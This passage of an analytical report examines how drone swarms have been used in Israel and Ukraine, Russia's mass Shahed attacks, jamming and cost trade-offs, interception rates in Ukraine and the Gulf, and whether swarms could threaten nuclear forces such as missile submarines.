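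Defense Update, a defence news site, gives the swarms a larger role. It reports that they flew more than 30 missions and destroyed dozens of targets, and that they found targets, struck them and checked the damage within minutes. But it also says the company's network could call in mortars, artillery and aircraft, so other weapons could strike the targets that drones found. The article dates the unit's first operation to 6 May, four days before the fighting began. The commander's more modest account is therefore safer to rely on.

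It is also unclear how much the drones coordinated. If soldiers assigned each drone an area before take-off, the drones did not need to communicate. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, said it was uncertain whether this was the first swarm attack. He defined a swarm as several aircraft flying together for a specific mission. That definition is broad enough to include a drone light show, so it covers Israel's drones but might also cover many earlier ones.

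### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

The best-documented use of swarm software in combat involves Swarmer, a company founded by a Ukrainian, Serhii Kupriienko, and now based in Texas. In a common arrangement, one drone scouts a Russian trench and two others strike it. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal report in which a Ukrainian officer said his unit typically used three drones. Other units had used up to eight. Swarmer had tested 25 together and was preparing a test with about 100.

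The operator chooses the target and the types and number of drones, and the software works out how to use them. If one drone fails or runs low on power, the others adjust their roles. The Camp Blanding test did not require this kind of collaboration, though it is much easier for three drones than for a hundred. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines and later used it increasingly to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

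The developers say that the operator decides whether to strike, although that headline suggests that the drones choose what to attack, and Kupriienko has said that operators "set the target and the drones do the rest". Fink and Westlake, who write as developers of such systems, also describe an operator who checks the drones' information, confirms the target and makes the final decision. Used this way, the drones would be semi-autonomous weapons under the American directive. As long as a person had selected the target, they would remain so even if they flew the last stretch without help, which one adviser quoted by Kryzhanivska says Ukrainian drones have long been able to do.

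Swarmer's figures for combat use grew quickly and then became less precise. Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) gives a total of more than 70,000 operations in September 2025. A month later, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) put the total at over 82,000. By early 2026 Swarmer was reporting more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, and it repeated that round number in its November results (Swarmer, 2026).

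It is unclear from these totals how many missions involved drones cooperating. The officer in the Wall Street Journal report said his unit had used the software in more than 100 operations. At about that rate, Swarmer would need up to 700 units using its software to reach the total it claimed that September. Either some units use the software far more heavily or the company also counts simpler missions, perhaps including flights by single drones. Kryzhanivska noted that specialist publications disagreed at the time about whether the swarms were still being tested or were in regular use.

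Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, sounds much less impressed. *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026 that swarming software exists "but it is not combat proven yet". The disagreement is partly about definitions. Pavlenko uses "swarm" only for drones that AI coordinates to strike a target without an operator's involvement, which would exclude attacks that a person has to approve. Still, he isn't selling swarm software, and his remark is a reason not to treat 100,000 missions as proof that large autonomous swarms work.

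### Why Russia's mass attacks are mostly salvos

Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in December 2025, or about 166 a day, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). About 60 per cent were strike drones and the rest were decoys. Russia mixes the two and varies their routes and altitudes to overload Ukraine's defences and make them waste interceptors.

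Planners can arrange all of this before launch. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) says there is no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds divide targets among themselves, take over the missions of lost drones or reorganise an attack in response to what they detect. It also points out that Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, relied on careful planning, not a swarm.

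The timing of Russia's attacks also suggests a lack of coordination. Pavlenko said that when Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, they reach a target area 200 km away at different times, which gives the defenders time to react. Over that distance, for example, a drone flying at 180 km/h would arrive nearly seven minutes after one flying at 200 km/h. Drones that exchanged their positions could correct this by slowing down the ones in front.

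Better planning, such as launching the slower drones first, might also correct much of it. Tollast, writing for RUSI, reports that Russia's salvos seem to become less efficient when they grow to hundreds of drones, and he links this to a lack of mission-planning software. Russia could therefore make its attacks considerably more dangerous without developing a swarm.

Some of the drones now communicate with each other. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) describes Chinese-made mesh modems that Russia first tried on small Gerbera drones and then fitted to Shaheds. Each modem can relay messages over 100 km or more, and Beskrestnov said that the network could keep working even after Ukraine had destroyed 80 per cent of the drones. That must depend on which drones survive, because a gap longer than the modems' range would break the chain.

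The network's main purpose is to let a person steer the drone. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* explains that an ordinary Shahed, which Russia calls the Geran-2, can attack only a fixed target programmed before launch. With a camera and a mesh modem, an operator can watch its video and direct it at a moving target. Examples from December 2025 include a Turkish cargo ship hit during attacks on the Odesa area and, reportedly, a moving train about 80 km from the Belarusian border.

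The drones cooperate more in relaying signals than in attacking. The network adjusts when it loses a drone, but none of these accounts describes another drone taking over the lost one's target without an operator's instruction. Luftlage doubts how far Russia could extend the system to mass attacks, because each relay reduces the available bandwidth and people can manage only a limited number of drones. Pavlenko said that Russian forces struggled to use more than ten piloted drones at once against a distant area. But the modems give Russia some of the technology a swarm needs, and software that divided targets among the drones could later use the same links.

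### Jamming, cost and training in combat

The larger American tests did little to show how swarms cope with jamming, and Chinese claims on the subject are hard to check. In Ukraine, jamming affects almost every design decision. According to Ukrainska Pravda, Swarmer's drones are less vulnerable to it because they coordinate over short distances. A radio signal weakens with roughly the square of the distance in open air, so a signal from 100 metres away is about 10,000 times as strong as one from an identical transmitter 10 km away. A jammer therefore has to be much closer or more powerful to drown out a nearby drone than a distant one. At one stage, Swarmer's drones also overloaded their own network by exchanging too much information.

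Radio links can also help the defenders. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine tries to detect and jam the signals of Russia's mesh modems. Russia can reduce this risk by switching the modem on only near the target, although an operator then has less time to steer. It can also use more frequencies. Haladei (2025), in *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control*, reported that Ukraine had captured modems from a second manufacturer that worked in other bands, so jamming the original band would no longer be enough.

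Ukraine has had some success with less ambitious technology. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and navigate without GPS. The operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes. This is single-operator control, and the drones do not need to respond to each other. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system, although the ministry did not say how many deliveries the battalion had made before or whether it also received more drones. The drones still depend on secure communications, so the ministry overstates their resistance to electronic warfare when it calls them "invulnerable".

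Use in combat has also revealed some of the costs that most tests did not report. A Russian mesh modem costs about $7,000, and Luftlage cites a Ukrainian estimate of about $70,000 for a Geran-2. The modem therefore adds around 10 per cent to the cost of the drone, not counting a good camera. Fitting one to each of the 3,065 strike drones launched in December 2025 would have cost about $21 million, enough to buy roughly 300 more drones without modems. The modem is worth its price for hitting a moving train, which an ordinary Shahed cannot do, but much less so for hitting a fixed target such as a power station.

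Swarmer's drones also cost more than ordinary ones, which may limit how many Ukraine can buy. In a 2018 American military simulation described by UAS Vision, 800 drones in a swarm destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 drones acting independently. If that held in combat, it would be worth paying 25 per cent more for a drone that could swarm, and possibly more than that. But the simulation assumed that the two types were otherwise identical, whereas in Ukraine the price of a swarming drone also depends on how well its radio resists jamming.

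The officer who used Swarmer's software said that a mission took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. With three drones in a typical group, that is one person per drone instead of three, a large reduction but still far from one person commanding a swarm alone. Kupriienko said that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones but that the numbers were lower in practice, mainly because crews had to prepare each drone by hand, which better coordination software does not change.

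Swarms may require less skill from pilots. Kupriienko's company wants ordinary soldiers to set a mission and leave the flying to software. That could help Ukraine, where Tollast says only 5,000 people completed drone training last year. But someone has to train the software to recognise targets, and a British drone pilot at the 2026 experiment called adding images of battlefield objects a "mammoth task".

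Commanders must also learn when their information is good enough to launch. Fink and Westlake say that Ukrainian forces have developed practical thresholds for this, many of which vary by unit and type of mission. They warn that once a group of drones has lost contact in contested airspace, there may be little chance to correct a mistake about the target's location.

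## Whether swarms can overwhelm defences

Enough drones will get past any defence that has a limited number of shots, whether or not the drones cooperate. Cooperation mainly affects how much damage the drones that get through do. In recent wars, defenders have usually stopped between 75 and 95 per cent of the long-range drones launched at them. The latest drop in Ukraine's interception rate came when Russia introduced faster drones, not when it launched the most drones.

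### What numbers add and what coordination adds

Suppose a defender has 40 single-use interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying the drone it is sent against. If 42 drones attack and every interceptor goes after a different one, the defender destroys 32 on average. The other ten get through, eight because the interceptors miss them and two because no interceptors are left.

On average, eight drones would get through in an attack by 40, and 48 would get through in an attack by 80. Doubling the attack multiplies the number that get through by six because the defences are saturated after 40 drones and cannot stop any more.

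Coordination matters once the surviving drones choose what to hit. In a simplified case, ten drones survive to attack ten targets, and each destroys whatever target it aims at.

- If each survivor picks a target at random, a given target escapes all ten drones with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On average the drones hit 10 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5 targets.
- If a planner shares out the targets evenly before launch, each target starts with four or five drones. The interceptors happen to destroy all the drones meant for some targets and leave two or three for others, so the survivors hit about 7.0 targets on average.
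- If the survivors reallocate the targets in flight, they hit all ten.

Reallocation therefore adds about three targets to what a good plan achieves. Buying more drones that can't cooperate could do nearly as well. If cooperation added a quarter to the price of each drone, the same money would buy 52 simple ones. On average, 20 of them would get through, and if the plan had divided the drones evenly among the targets, those 20 would hit about 9.3 targets.

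The example assumes that one hit per target is enough, that every drone has the range to reach any target, that the drones can track which of their group have survived, and that they can agree on a new plan in time, for instance through an auction. The last two conditions usually depend on radio links. If the defender jams those links, each drone keeps the target it had at launch, and the average number of targets hit falls from 10 back to 7.0. If the drones had no plan to fall back on, the average would be 6.5. In this example, jamming saves at least three targets on average without bringing down any drones, although drones that could detect which targets were already burning might recover some of the loss.

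The defender also needs to coordinate its interceptors. If each of the 40 interceptors chose one of the 42 drones at random, some would chase the same drone, and about 19 drones would get through instead of ten.

### Whether more weapons favour the attacker or the defender

The example keeps the number of interceptors fixed, but a defender who sees a rival building drones will buy more interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides' investments grow together, the growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

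Their model of a ground invasion shows why. In the model, an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border, and no more than 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at one point. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its soldiers evenly across the points. The attacker loses two soldiers for each defender at the point it attacks.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
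|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 |

The attacker gains at first by massing soldiers where the line is thin, but no thin place is left once the defender has enough soldiers everywhere. The same pattern should appear in other kinds of conflict if four conditions hold: low spending leaves some approaches poorly covered, the defender can eventually cover them all, a fully covered approach lets almost nothing through, and an attack that fails on every approach fails as a whole.

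Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the third of these conditions. In a standard model, the expected number of missiles that hit a ship is

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor works and Q the chance that a missile which gets through hits the ship. If P is 0.8 and Q is 1, 40 missiles against 40 interceptors produce eight hits, and 400 against 400 produce 80. The defender stops the same share each time, but the ship has to survive ten times as many hits. A solid wall of interceptors would solve the problem, but they would get in each other's way.

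Defensive drones might form such a wall, because they can hover, coordinate closely and perhaps attack several intruders in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that drones will eventually favour the defender in this way. They note that their result matters less if defenders rely mainly on guns or weapons that affect a whole area.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia fit the early part of the pattern, in which the attacker exploits gaps. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a RUSI study that found about a tenth of attacking drones reach their targets. Russia has too many scattered sites to protect them all. Ukraine has become better at picking undefended ones, especially those where flammable material lets a few drones do a lot of damage.

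There is much less evidence for the later part, in which the defender closes the gaps. The closest is a US Army trial described by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin (2026). A truck launched defensive drones that formed a three-dimensional "wall" in front of an attacking swarm and reshaped it when the attackers split up. The wall remained effective after two drones temporarily lost contact. Lockheed Martin reported that the defenders could lock on to attackers, but it did not report that they destroyed any or say how many drones flew on either side. Protecting one base this way is also far easier than protecting a whole country.

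### How autonomy can help either side

Autonomy changes both what weapons can do and how many an army can afford to use. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn argues that autonomy's overall effect on attack and defence depends on four things.

It is unclear which military uses of AI will matter most. A swarm might exhaust an enemy's air defences so that crewed aircraft can follow safely, but AI can also improve those defences. Self-driving trucks could supply an advancing army, but might not respond properly to an ambush.

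Reliability problems probably favour the defender, who knows the ground and can arrange it to confuse the attacker's machines. Software trained on images of tanks in sunshine may fail to recognise a tank in fog or behind a tree. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away.

However, a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may attack more readily. Finally, Kallenborn expects defensive weapons to be cheaper because they can stay still and wait on familiar ground. This is true of a mine, but an interceptor has to catch the drone it is chasing, so a faster attacking drone can make defence more expensive.

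Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that forecasters often go wrong by assuming that only the attacker's technology will improve. They examined how radars detect drones and found that a drone's small size shortens the detection range only slightly. Engineers can adjust the filters that make radars ignore slow objects, and a radar on a mast or an aircraft can detect drones flying low. The study covers drones over 600 kg facing modern, connected air defences, so its findings do not apply to swarms of small drones. Still, it gives some support to King's doubts about an attacker's advantage.

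### Weapons against many drones

In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) argue that no single weapon can stop every drone, and recommend several layers of weapons and sensors, plus shelters and other protection for when drones get through. Even a small attack can succeed. In October 2023, militias sent two drones against al-Asad, an air base in Iraq. American troops shot one down and damaged the other, but it still injured several people.

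Finding the drones is often the hardest step, because many air-defence radars are designed to detect fast, high-flying jets. The defender then has a few minutes at most to identify the drones and choose a weapon.

| Defence | Main limit against many drones |
|---|---|
| Guns | Short range, and each gun fires at one drone at a time |
| Interceptor drones | Usually at least one for each attacker, and they must be fast enough to catch it |
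| Jamming | Can affect many drones at once, but not those that need no radio signal |
| Lasers | Must stay on each drone long enough to damage it |
| High-power microwaves | Can disable many drones at once, but only nearby and within the beam |

Missiles, like interceptor drones, can each be used only once, and they cost far more. In 2023 Major General Sean Gainey, then head of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that in a large attack "you won't have enough interceptors". *Pentagon’s counter-drone office to demo swarm destruction in 2024* (Judson, 2023) reports that he wanted to combine interceptors with jamming, microwaves and 30 mm guns. Bell (2022) judged in *Countering Swarms* that existing defences gave mixed results and were mostly intended for small numbers of drones that did not swarm.

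Microwave weapons disrupt drones' electronics with a burst of energy. The American manufacturer Epirus (2025) reports that its Leonidas weapon disabled all 61 drones flown against it on 26 August 2025, including 49 with a single pulse. In the worked example, 49 drones would have used up all 40 interceptors. *Epirus Demonstrates Successful HPM Effects Against Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (James, 2026) reports that in a December 2025 test Leonidas also disabled drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which are immune to ordinary jamming because they don't use radio.

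The 49 drones were small quadcopters similar to commercial ones, according to Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025). Larger drones with shielded electronics might be harder to disable. A pulse works best on drones that are close together. In an earlier part of the August trial, two groups of three flew in from opposite directions. A real swarm could coordinate to arrive from many directions at once, which might help more drones survive. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider microwaves the technology most capable of defeating swarms, but warn that unrealistic copies of enemy drones and crude tests of electromagnetic weapons have given the Pentagon false confidence.

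Soldiers have begun to use microwave weapons outside company trials. The U.S. Army's *US Army, Philippine Air Force test counter-drone systems at Balikatan 2025* (2025) describes how an air-defence unit took one to a live-fire exercise in the Philippines, the weapon's first test in a tropical climate.

A laser does not run out of ammunition, but drones can still overwhelm it because it needs time to destroy each one. If it needs five seconds per drone, and the drones take a minute to cross its range, it can stop 12 of them. A thirteenth arriving with the rest gets through, however little each shot costs. The U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* quotes a senior official who said a laser system had found and destroyed "a multitude of incoming threats", both drones and cruise missiles, in a recent test. Outsiders cannot work out the system's limit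 without knowing the number of targets and their spacing. The Pentagon has awarded two agreements, worth up to $847 million in total, to turn laser prototypes into weapons that factories can produce.

### Cost per shot and cost per drone

A Shahed costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, and the Patriot missile that might shoot it down costs more than $4 million, according to Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?*. A defender who fires one Patriot missile at a Shahed therefore spends at least 80 times as much as the attacker, and possibly 200 times.

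Few defenders use Patriots against every drone. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) reports that Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $2,000 to $4,000 each and succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. If three interceptors each have an independent 60 per cent chance of stopping a drone, they will stop it 94 per cent of the time and cost at most $12,000, less than even a cheap Shahed. Ukraine says it made over 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025. The crews, radars and software that guide them add to the cost, but defence can still be cheaper than attack.

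A defender deciding whether to fire should weigh the price of the missile against the damage it is likely to prevent, not against the price of the attacking drone. If a $4 million missile has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise do $20 million of damage, it prevents $16 million of damage on average, so firing it makes sense even if the drone cost $20,000. The calculation changes when missiles are scarce, because one fired at a drone cannot be used against a ballistic missile the next night.

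Over a whole campaign, the cost gap may be smaller than the Patriot comparison suggests. NDTV's *The Curious Reason Iran Eased Down Its 'Drone Swarms' After March 9* cites estimates that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spent between $1.45 billion and $2.28 billion defending against Iran's attacks. The lower figure is about eight times the low estimate of Iran's spending, $177 million. Both countries' figures are outside estimates.

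Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, thinks it is a mistake to focus too narrowly on this imbalance. He told the Financial Times that what each side can afford matters more, in an article carried by The Irish Times as *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026). The article mentions an Israeli laser with a promised cost of "almost zero" per interception, excluding the price of the laser. Karako's main advice was to stop the launches, because defenders cannot rely on interception indefinitely.

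### How many drones defenders have stopped

If numbers alone overwhelm a defence, the share of drones it stops should fall as attacks grow. In the worked example, that share falls from 80 per cent in an attack by 40 drones to 40 per cent in an attack by 80. The evidence from recent wars comes mainly from salvos, so it is of little use for judging drones that reallocate targets in flight.

In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iran attacked the Gulf states with drones and missiles. By 8 March the UAE had detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342, according to official figures in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The UAE then published less about its results. The Elrom Center (2026), at Tel Aviv University, puts the total intercepted by the ceasefire on 8 April at 2,256, but the number that got through cannot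 be calculated from this figure alone.

Ukraine's figures cover a longer period, but they come from several sources that may count decoys and jammed drones differently, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Place and period | Drones launched or detected | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, February 2025 | Not given | 98% |
| Ukraine, October 2025 | Not given | 80% |
| UAE, to 8 March 2026 | 1,422 | 94% |
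| Ukraine, June 2026 | 5,749 | 92% |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | 6,473 | 75% |
| Ukraine, November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% |

The 2025 figures come from Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s “counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%* (2026), which also reports that Russia launched steadily fewer long-range drones from August 2025. Larger numbers alone therefore do not explain the low interception rate that October.

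Figures from mid-2026 also show no sign that larger numbers of drones overwhelmed Ukraine's defences. Russia launched a record 8,150 drones in May, 42 per cent more than in June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s drone barrages slowed in June. Its bombers are worn out* (2026). Yet KAS, a German political foundation, counts 634 drones that got past the defences in May and 571 in June. In three major attacks in June and early July, Ukraine stopped between 93 and 96 per cent of the drones, slightly more than its average for June.

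Faster drones caused more trouble. In late summer Russia began launching thousands of jet-powered drones, which Ukraine's cheap interceptors struggle to catch. Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of the 2,730 launched in September. In October it stopped 66 per cent of jet drones and 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). In one week of late November, 255 jet drones and only about 70 others got through, by Vivdych's count in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026). Jet drones made up about 44 per cent of the drones launched that month, according to Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026).

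By 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, was claiming that Ukraine shot down 80 per cent of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds. The Shahed figure is higher than his general staff's recent figures. The improvement against jet-powered drones has been expensive. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of them and that air-to-air missiles are in short supply. Russia could therefore still overwhelm the defences gradually by exhausting Ukraine's missile stocks, even if no single attack is too large to stop.

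Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish changes in the number of weapons from changes in how well each one works. Changes in how well weapons work have driven the recent swings in advantage in Ukraine, as Russia adopted a faster drone and Ukraine found ways to hit it. It is therefore hard to tell from this war whether larger numbers on both sides would eventually help the defender.

Drones can also do serious damage even when most are intercepted. KAS reports that Russian drones hit 485 objects in June, though Ukraine stopped about nine in ten that month. Crowded skies also led to friendly fire in the Gulf, where Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. Ballistic missiles are more likely than drones to get through. Ukraine stopped only 8 per cent of Russia's ballistic missiles between September and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted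 only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

### Why the answer matters for stability

Calcara and colleagues summarise the usual theory that technology favouring the attacker encourages arms races and rewards whoever moves first. Saturating an opponent's defences can reward the first mover even when the two forces are equal.

Suppose two rivals each have 40 interceptors like those in the worked example, and every drone that gets through destroys a different enemy drone on the ground. With 40 drones each, the side that strikes first gets eight through. The other side has 32 left to send back, and about six of those get through, so striking first gains little. With 80 drones each, the first strike gets 48 through, which again leaves the other side with 32 drones, about six of which get through. Doubling the drones on both sides therefore increases the advantage of striking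 first from about two hits to about 42.

Adding interceptors or hiding the drones well would shrink that advantage. But if the drones are easy to find, Karako's advice to stop the launches becomes a reason to attack in a crisis before the other side has launched anything.

Some theorists dispute that an attacker's advantage always makes states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must then arm heavily to prevent war, and any war that does occur is large. A very strong advantage is less harmful than a moderate one because wars are smaller and quicker. But war is still likely, so the model gives little reason to worry less about crisis stability between nuclear powers.

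If Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern holds for drones, two rivals that began building drones and interceptors at the same time could become less secure for years before either could protect itself. They could also run out of money or go to war before then.

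## Whether swarms threaten nuclear forces

Small drones can destroy nuclear-capable bombers parked in the open, as Ukraine showed in June 2025. Nobody has shown that such drones can find submarines in the open ocean, follow moving missile launchers, or break into underground silos. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to disable nearly all of its weapons at about the same time, because even a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

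### Johnson's four scenarios

Johnson, who argues that perceptions of military AI matter as much as its capabilities, sketches four missions in which swarms might help to disarm a nuclear power:

1. Finding mobile launchers. Drones search for missiles carried on vehicles, and for the command and communications systems that serve them.
2. Assisting missile delivery. Drones help existing weapons, including nuclear missiles, to find their targets and get past missile defences.
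3. Suppressing defences. Drones attack or jam air defences, warning radars and communications to clear the way for a disarming strike.
4. Hunting submarines. Drones in the air, on the surface and under water find missile submarines and disable or sink them.

In the first three missions, other weapons would cause most of the destruction. A drone that finds a launcher, for example, may have to call in a missile to destroy it. Swarms therefore add to the danger mainly when the attacker already has enough accurate missiles but does not know where to aim them or cannot get them past defences.

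The second mission could help either side. Small drones could jam or distract the radars that guide interceptors, though they cannot keep up with a ballistic missile. An attacker might use them in a first strike, but a country that had already lost most of its missiles might also use the drones to get the rest through, which would make its threat to retaliate more credible. Johnson also suggests that a swarm could form a wall against incoming missiles, which would make retaliation harder.

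The third mission depends on whether drones can saturate air defences. Even if they can, a clear path helps only if the attacker knows where the targets are.

In 2020, Johnson thought drones were unlikely to become a credible threat to nuclear forces within five years. Small drones had short ranges, and many countries keep their nuclear forces, apart from submarines, far inland, so another vehicle would have to carry the drones close to them.

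### Missile submarines

Some analysts argue that cheap sensors could make submarines easier to find. Hambling (2016), in *The Inescapable Net*, predicted that over the following decade, large numbers of cheap uncrewed craft would badly disrupt naval operations that rely on stealth. David Stupples argued in a 2025 article for City St George's, a university in London, that networks of intelligent machines would make even the quietest submarine harder to hide. Satellite radar can detect the faint surface ripples a submarine causes, and magnetic sensors are improving. According to Asia Times, Stupples thinks the oceans could become transparent to sensors in the mid-2030s.

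A search for submarines might not need to cover a whole ocean. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, has proposed concentrating uncrewed sensors in an opponent's home waters and at chokepoints, the narrow passages submarines use to reach deep water. Johnson likewise argues that swarms could detect submarines at chokepoints as they emerge from port.

Johnson also cites the British rear admiral John Gower as if he thought a fairly even spread of sensors could make a search of the open ocean viable. Gower argued the opposite in BASIC's *Concerning SSBN Vulnerability*, a reply to Hambling. He wrote that he would be surprised if a viable plan needed fewer than high tens of thousands or low hundreds of thousands of underwater drones, which he called "still unworkable".

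Gower began with the size of the ocean. The open North Atlantic and Norwegian Sea cover about 4.5 million square nautical miles, or 15 million square kilometres. A drone that can detect a submarine 1 km away in any direction covers about 3 square kilometres, so watching the whole area at once would take nearly 5 million drones. Fewer drones could cover the area by moving around, but they would leave gaps that a submarine could pass through.

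Chokepoints require far fewer drones. British missile submarines have to pass north or south of Ireland to reach deep water, and Gower estimated that several hundred drones could form a barrier across both routes if each had a range of 1 km. With a more realistic range of 500 metres, it would take about 1,000.

Gower objected that coastal waters are noisy, that trawlers would scoop up many of the drones, and that whoever laid the barrier would have to do so near British waters without being caught. Soviet ships and submarines waited near the same routes for most of the Cold War and, by his account, failed to detect the submarines passing through. Gower had overseen the annual assessment of threats to Britain's deterrent from 2008 to 2014, but the assessments are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they support his confidence.

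The chokepoint argument applies more strongly to China, whose submarines can reach the open Pacific only through a few passages. One of these, the Miyako Strait, is about 250 km wide. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study which estimated that a sonar towed behind a ship could detect the sound of a slow submarine there from 1 to 6 km away, depending on conditions. Covering the strait would therefore take a line of about 21 such sonars in the best case and 125 in the worst. Large arrays fixed to the seabed could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 km away, so drones may not be the best way to guard a strait.

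China can also avoid the chokepoints. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025) reports that China's newer JL-3 missile has a range of more than 10,000 km. A submarine in the Bohai Sea, between China and Korea, could hit much of the American west coast without leaving waters that China protects.

#### Following a submarine

Detecting a submarine at a chokepoint reveals its position only at that moment. To destroy it in a later crisis, an attacker has to follow it or find it again. Submarines are usually followed with passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. It gives the direction of a noise but not a reliable distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre and take more bearings to locate the submarine. Stefanick argues that an underwater drone would need to do this quietly for a long time while moving at least as fast as the submarine.

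Energy seriously limits the range and endurance of underwater drones. A Chinese study modelled a large drone with an improved hydrogen-oxygen power system and found that it could travel 560 km at 19 km/h (about 30 hours) or 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h (about 12 days). A nuclear-powered submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines or a small reactor would give a drone more range but make it noisier or much more expensive.

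In principle, the drones in a swarm could track a submarine in turn, each handing over to another before its power ran out. But the submarine's route would be unknown, so replacements would have to be waiting throughout its patrol area. Stefanick calculates that if each drone could signal others up to 10 km away, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones, plus others travelling to their stations or under repair. The submarine could probably also hear a signal that carried 10 km.

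Radio does not travel far through seawater, so the mesh networks that connect aerial drones would not work deep under water. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI might one day coordinate swarms to find and follow missile submarines, though it calls real-time data transmission in deep water "a distant aspiration". Drones could surface to report, but the submarine would have moved by the time the message arrived.

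#### Searching protected waters

Russia and China keep their missile submarines mainly in bastions, areas near home that their ships, aircraft and sensors can defend. Stefanick estimates how long ten American attack submarines would take to find five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. He assumes that the Americans know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in, detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

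If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Because they move, they can enter an area that the searchers have already covered. The chance of having found a particular submarine after t days is then roughly

P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

The chance of finding a given submarine is only 63 per cent after 63 days and takes about 180 days to reach 95 per cent. Even then, if the five searches are independent, the chance that at least one submarine is still hidden is 23 per cent. Uncrewed vehicles could add searchers and shorten the time, but these assumptions already heavily favour the attacker.

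In practice, the defender would have hidden sensors, and the longer an intruder searches, the more likely it is to pass one. The defender could also use decoys. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and travel about 1,400 km. Each decoy would give the searchers another contact to investigate. Stefanick concludes that new sensors and drones are more likely to protect missile submarines than to expose them, because this equipment is easier to install and maintain close to home. He thinks reliable covert trailing by underwater drones is unlikely for another decade or two.

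Missile submarines have not always been safe. Stefanick quotes a former American commander, David Jeremiah, who recalled that the US Navy knew "exactly where" Soviet submarines were during the Cold War. American submarines were so much quieter that they could follow Soviet ones from port. Russia's newest submarines are nearly as quiet as American ones, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

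#### Recent assessments

Specialists still disagree, but the most detailed recent work is sceptical. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviewed the technologies in the debate and found that only one, AI analysis of passive sonar, could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, is more pessimistic and suggests that the task of countering future detection methods "may be insuperable".

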